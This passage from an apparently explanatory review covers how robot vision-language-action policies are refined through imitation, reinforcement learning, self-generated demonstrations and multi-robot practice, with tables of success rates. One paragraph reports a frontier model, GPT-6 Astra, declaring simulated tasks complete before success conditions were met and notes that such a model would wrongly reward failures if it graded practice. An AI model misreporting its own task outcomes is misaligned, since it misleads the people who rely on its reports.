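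### Starting reinforcement learning from the imitation model

Because the reinforcement learning model started from 140 demonstrations and not from the imitation model, that experiment doesn't measure what refinement adds to a fully trained copy. Poyarkov, Staroverov and Panov (2026), in *Leveraging Offline Supervision for Efficient and Generalizable Reinforcement Learning*, repeated the experiment and included that comparison. In the table, the "warm-up model" is the one that has seen only a few demonstrations:

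| Training | Familiar | Vision | Meaning | Execution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 82% | 74% | 60% | 46% |
| Imitation, then 1 million steps of PPO | 87% | 78% | 69% | 51% |
| Warm-up, then 1 million steps of PPO | 75% | 65% | 62% | 67% |
| Warm-up, then 2 million steps of PPO | 92% | 76% | 75% | 82% |
| Warm-up, then 1 million steps of guided PPO | 93% | 76% | 76% | 79% |

Practice improved the imitation model's every score, but execution rose by only 5 points. After the same amount of practice, the model that started from the warm-up scored 16 points higher on execution but lower on everything else. Poyarkov and colleagues suggest that a model that has closely fitted the demonstrations is harder to change with reinforcement learning. This is consistent with the web-task result that long imitation makes a model's outputs less varied.

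The guided version starts from the warm-up model instead of the imitation model, and adds a penalty for acting differently from the imitation model. The penalty stays constant for the first 100,000 steps and fades to zero by step 300,000, so the demonstrations guide early practice without limiting the final policy. This worked about as well as ordinary PPO with twice as much training, although each result comes from at most two training runs.

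The reproduction also slightly weakens the original comparison. Its imitation model, trained on only 2,000 demonstrations and stopped early, succeeded in 62 per cent of unfamiliar tests, compared with about 55 per cent for the published model, which was trained on 16,000. The published model had probably trained past its best point, as imitation models did in the card games. But even the better imitation model was far behind reinforcement learning at execution.

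Ordinary rewards may not be enough to make a model's vision robust. *What to Ignore, What to React* (2026) added training objectives for visual robustness to PPO and raised OpenVLA's average success from 77.9 to 87.0 per cent in tests with new textures, lighting, target positions and clutter.

### Learning to pick and forgetting to place

A few demonstrations are often enough to adapt a VLA to a particular robot, but training on them can damage its other skills. Garg, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning VLAs with Self-Demonstrated Generative Control for Multi-Task Manipulation*, ran π0.5 on a two-armed robot whose grippers and cameras probably differed from those in the model's original training. The robot usually moved towards the right object but never grasped it.

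They fine-tuned it on 30 demonstrations of picking up a red or green cube, just over two minutes of data. The model learned to pick up cubes but stopped trying to place objects in containers, even when the instruction told it to:

| Training | Picks up the cube | Heads for the right container | Completes pick-and-place |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 0% | 25% | 0% |
| Pick demonstrations | 65% | 0% | 0% |
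| Pick demonstrations and own attempts | 90% | 90% | 55% |
| Human demonstrations of both | 95% | 90% | 65% |

The 0 per cent success at placing after fine-tuning is slightly misleading, because the original model also scored 0 per cent on this robot. But the original model did attempt to place, heading for the right container in a quarter of trials, and after fine-tuning it never did.

The remedy in the third row needed no demonstrations of placing. Garg and colleagues had the original π0.5 try pick-and-place tasks on the new robot and recorded its movements. They then trained the model to imitate an equal mix of these attempts and the human demonstrations. In the 15 attempts they analysed, every grasp failed, but the arm usually went to the right object and then to the right container. The model could learn how to grip from the human demonstrations and where to go next from its own attempts.

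This method uses no reward and counts failed attempts as much as successful ones, so it is not reinforcement learning. People did, however, remove attempts that never approached the right object or that risked damage. This filtering matters because, in one test, a model trained with poorly filtered attempts did worse than one trained on human demonstrations alone.

The situations in the recordings also matter. Garg and colleagues generated the original model's actions for the situations in the human pick-and-place demonstrations, and trained on those actions instead. The success rate fell to zero, perhaps because the original model had never reached such situations itself.

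Training a model on its own attempts preserved pushing and pouring, two skills that appeared in none of the fine-tuning data, better than training it on human demonstrations of every fine-tuning task. Six people rated videos without knowing which model they showed. The model trained on its own attempts tried to push when asked in 82 per cent of ratings and to pour in 94 per cent, compared with 38 and 43 per cent for the model trained on human demonstrations. Human demonstrations gave better results on the tasks they covered, especially putting laundry in a basket (90 per cent against 40).

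Forgetting was also severe in simulation. A model that averaged 91 per cent success across ten tasks fell to 17 per cent after learning to stack blocks from demonstrations, and success on six of them fell to zero. Adding ten of the model's own attempts at each old task to the training data kept the average at 71 per cent, but success at stacking unfamiliar objects fell from 57 to 45 per cent. The method also preserves the original model's weaknesses, and performance on old tasks that the model did badly got worse as the researchers added more attempts.

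### Whether practice with rewards also causes forgetting

Reinforcement learning also trains on the model's own attempts, so it might avoid some of this damage. In *Simple Recipe Works*, Hu, Shim and colleagues (2026) used GRPO to teach a VLA one simulated task after another, without returning to earlier ones. On two sets of tasks, success on earlier tasks fell by no more than 1 point on average, and on a third set it rose by 2.4 points. Success on tasks the model was not trained on rose by 3 to 6 points. They credit the combination of a large pretrained model, low-rank adaptation and practice on the model's own actions, and found that removing any one of these increased forgetting.

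*VLA-OPD* (2026) compared imitation, reinforcement learning and on-policy distillation. Imitation reduced success on some unseen tasks to nearly zero, while the other two methods largely avoided this. In on-policy distillation, the student learns from a teacher's grades instead of rewards, so rewards may not be essential. The protection seems to come mainly from training on the model's own behaviour.

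### One policy refined by sixteen robots

All of those reinforcement learning results come from simulation. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning while Deploying*, refined a single π0.5 model on 16 real two-armed robots doing eight tasks. Four tasks involve stocking shelves, freezers and coolers in a grocery store. The other four, making tea, juice and cocktails and packing shoes, take three to five minutes each.

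The imitation-only model learned from 337 hours of human demonstrations. Refinement began with those demonstrations and another 316 hours of recordings: 89 hours of successful runs by earlier models, 39 hours of failed runs, and 188 hours in which operators deliberately explored ways to fail. The robots then practised for four hours, which gave about 60 robot-hours of new data. People took over when a robot needed correction, and the central computer sent out improved versions of the model during training.

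The only reward is 1 for an episode that ends in success, so a critic has to estimate which of thousands of movements contributed to it. The robot makes 30 movements a second, so a four-minute task has 7,200 steps. With a discount of 0.9999 per step, success at the end is worth $0.9999^{7200}$, or about 0.49, at the start. With a discount of 0.9, it would be worth almost nothing.

The critic estimates the value of about one second of movement at a time. Its estimate of what may follow is based on the scores of recorded actions in the next situation, using a fairly high score rather than the average. If eight of ten recorded actions score 0.2 and two score 0.9, the average is 0.34, but the 90th percentile is 0.9, which reflects what the robot could achieve by choosing well. The method uses a lower percentile when the critic's estimates are uncertain. The average score on the long tasks was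 91 per cent with this critic and 78 per cent with a more conventional one.

No task got worse than it had been under the imitation-only model:

| Task | Imitation only | Imitation with corrections | Refined on recordings | Refined with practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restocking shelves | 70% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Moving misplaced items | 88% | 92% | 100% | 100% |
| Stocking a freezer | 83% | 92% | 92% | 97% |
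| Stocking an open cooler | 95% | 100% | 95% | 98% |
| Making tea | 64% | 60% | 72% | 89% |
| Making juice | 66% | 66% | 74% | 90% |
| Making cocktails | 70% | 76% | 83% | 93% |
| Packing shoes | 70% | 90% | 86% | 92% |
| Average | 76% | 85% | 88% | 95% |

The grocery scores are success rates, but the scores for the long tasks are averages over individual steps, with half marks for a step that needed a second try. A score of 91 per cent therefore doesn't mean the robot completed 91 per cent of the drinks. If a task had six steps and each succeeded independently 91 per cent of the time, the robot would complete all six in 57 per cent of attempts. Wang and colleagues don't give the number of trials, so the 3-point gain on the open cooler could be chance.

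The second column shows results for HG-DAgger, a version of DAgger in which a person takes over when the robot goes wrong and the model imitates the corrections. It had about the same amount of practice as full refinement but no rewards. The traffic experiments lacked this kind of comparison. HG-DAgger achieved about four fifths of the gain from full refinement on the grocery tasks, but less than a quarter on the long tasks. Short tasks seem to need little more than practice and corrections, while rewards seem to matter more when the effect of a mistake appears minutes later.

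Even this comparison is not quite equal, because full refinement also learned from the 316 hours of extra recordings, including 89 hours of successes that HG-DAgger could have imitated. About 63 per cent of the average gain came from those recordings and the demonstrations, before the robots did any new practice. Learning from rewards doesn't guarantee an advantage. RECAP, another method that uses them, had two rounds of about 60 robot-hours and also averaged 85 per cent.

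All eight tasks were part of the training. The experiment shows that one policy can improve on several tasks without getting worse at any of them, but it doesn't test new tasks or the skills π0.5 had before fine-tuning.

### Refining only the difficult stages

Another way to protect a general policy is to leave its weights unchanged and train small controllers for the stages where it fails. Zhu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Generalists Act, Specialists Intervene*, did this for a robot that picks up an electrical connector and plugs it in. A VLA fine-tuned on 48 demonstrations moves the arm by default. A separate network monitors its progress and hands control to two specialists trained by reinforcement learning, one for gripping and one for insertion.

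The combination plugged in the connector in 23 of 35 trials, compared with 3 of 35 for the VLA alone. Rewards were not the only cause of this large gain on a real robot, since the specialists also had extra practice and an operator corrected them when they got stuck. Training the VLA to imitate the same corrections would show how much the rewards added.

Specialists can do harm even when the VLA's weights are left unchanged, because they can interrupt an attempt that would have worked. In 2,357 simulated episodes with altered conditions, the system succeeded in 226 that the VLA alone had failed, but it failed 137 that the VLA had completed, about 13 per cent of the VLA's successes. Some of the changes in both directions may be chance. Results also varied between models. On a set of long tasks, specialists helped the VLA that the researchers had used to develop the method, made no difference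 to two others, and reduced the successes of two more by one each in 30 episodes.

### The cost of real practice

Practice in simulation mainly takes computing time. In Poyarkov and colleagues' experiment, 2 million steps, at 80 steps per episode, gave 25,000 attempts at moving one object. The 16 robots in Wang and colleagues' system produced 1,604 episodes in an eight-hour run. At that rate, 25,000 episodes would take them about 125 hours. Moving one object could take less time than that because it is quicker than making tea, but someone would still have to put the objects back.

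PPO and GRPO make this worse because they normally use each batch of attempts once and then collect new ones. GRPO also needs repeated attempts from the same starting point, and real fruit and boxes are hard to reset. Wang and colleagues avoid both problems by training a critic on reusable recordings.

A good policy also produces few failures to learn from. If a freezer door jams once in 1,000 attempts, 16 robots working at that rate would meet it about once every five hours. The 188 hours of deliberately explored failures were one solution, but operators can only explore the failures they think of. Exploring failures on real machines also risks damage, and Wang and colleagues list the lack of any explicit treatment of safety as a limitation.

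Practice has the opposite problem when the starting policy almost never succeeds. Bhatia, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026), in *Adapting Generalist Robot Policies with Semantic Reinforcement Learning*, use practice to learn which instructions to give the VLA, rather than to adjust its movements directly. For example, their VLA fails when told to put a hammer on a plate and pick up a mushroom, partly because it confuses the hammer with other objects, but it responds better to "move down and grasp". Another model proposes several such instructions, and a critic learns from experience which ones lead to success.

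The search took fewer than 100 episodes per task on a real robot because it covers a few instructions instead of every possible movement. It can't create skills the robot lacks. In simulation, it improved performance on five of ten long tasks, but four remained unsolved by any of the methods tested.

Real practice also needs a way to detect success. A simulator can read an object's exact position, but a real robot needs a person, a sensor or another model to judge the result. Such judgments can be wrong. In *Can a Frontier VLM Serve as a Robot Policy for Memory-Dependent Manipulation?*, Jedlicki, Sethi and Yang (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra control a simulated robot in 800 episodes. In 25 of them, the model declared the task complete before it had met the simulator's conditions for success. In 23 of those 25, it had pushed a cube but not opened its gripper, which the simulator required.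 If a model that made the same mistake had graded a robot's practice, it would have rewarded those failures.

### General models with no robot training

Jedlicki and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra no training on these tasks, which require a robot to count, keep track of hidden objects or repeat a movement it has seen. It nevertheless succeeded in 92.1 per cent of episodes. The best system on the public leaderboard, which had trained on 1,587 demonstrations, scored 60.8 per cent, and the same system with about nine times as much data scored 75.5 per cent. The researchers adjusted their set-up partly on the test episodes, which may have raised Astra's score, but probably not by enough to explain the gap.

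The systems also produced different outputs. Astra chose where the gripper should go next, and a motion planner worked out how to move the arm there, whereas the leaderboard system output joint angles itself. In *Embo-Harness* (2026), when an Astra model had to output joint positions directly, it succeeded in only 20 per cent of attempts, 23 percentage points lower than with a higher-level interface. So general models still seem to depend on a conventional controller for the details of movement.

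They are also slow. Astra took an average of 18 seconds per decision, with the simulator paused, and made between nine and ten decisions per episode. It succeeded only 54 per cent of the time on a task that required pressing a button at the right moment.

Tests on real robots have given promising results but are less thorough. *Modern LLMs as robot control policies* (Toropov, 2026), a blog post from the data company Toloka, reports that Astra put the right object in the right container in 90 per cent of 20 scenes, at about $5 per episode. A conventional pipeline that Astra had programmed succeeded in 30 per cent. *On Agentic Manipulation Policies* (2026) describes a robot controlled by a general model that picked up a fruit too wide to grasp by pinning it against a heavier object and sliding the gripper underneath.

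Such models also seem to recover well from their own mistakes, which is where imitation is weakest. *AgentRoboCritic* (2026) lists recovery from failed movements among their main strengths and reports that they did much better than VLAs on several sets of tasks. But those VLAs weren't fine-tuned for the tasks, so the comparison doesn't show that a general model would beat a refined VLA like the one that makes tea.

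General models could also act as teachers for local policies. *Bridging Frontier Reasoning and Robot Execution* (2026) gives a general model a few successful demonstrations in its prompt, has it control a robot, and uses the recordings to train a local policy. The general model could also label the situations that the local policy reaches with the actions to take, as DAgger requires. Because each answer takes 18 seconds, it would have to do this from recordings after the robot had stopped.
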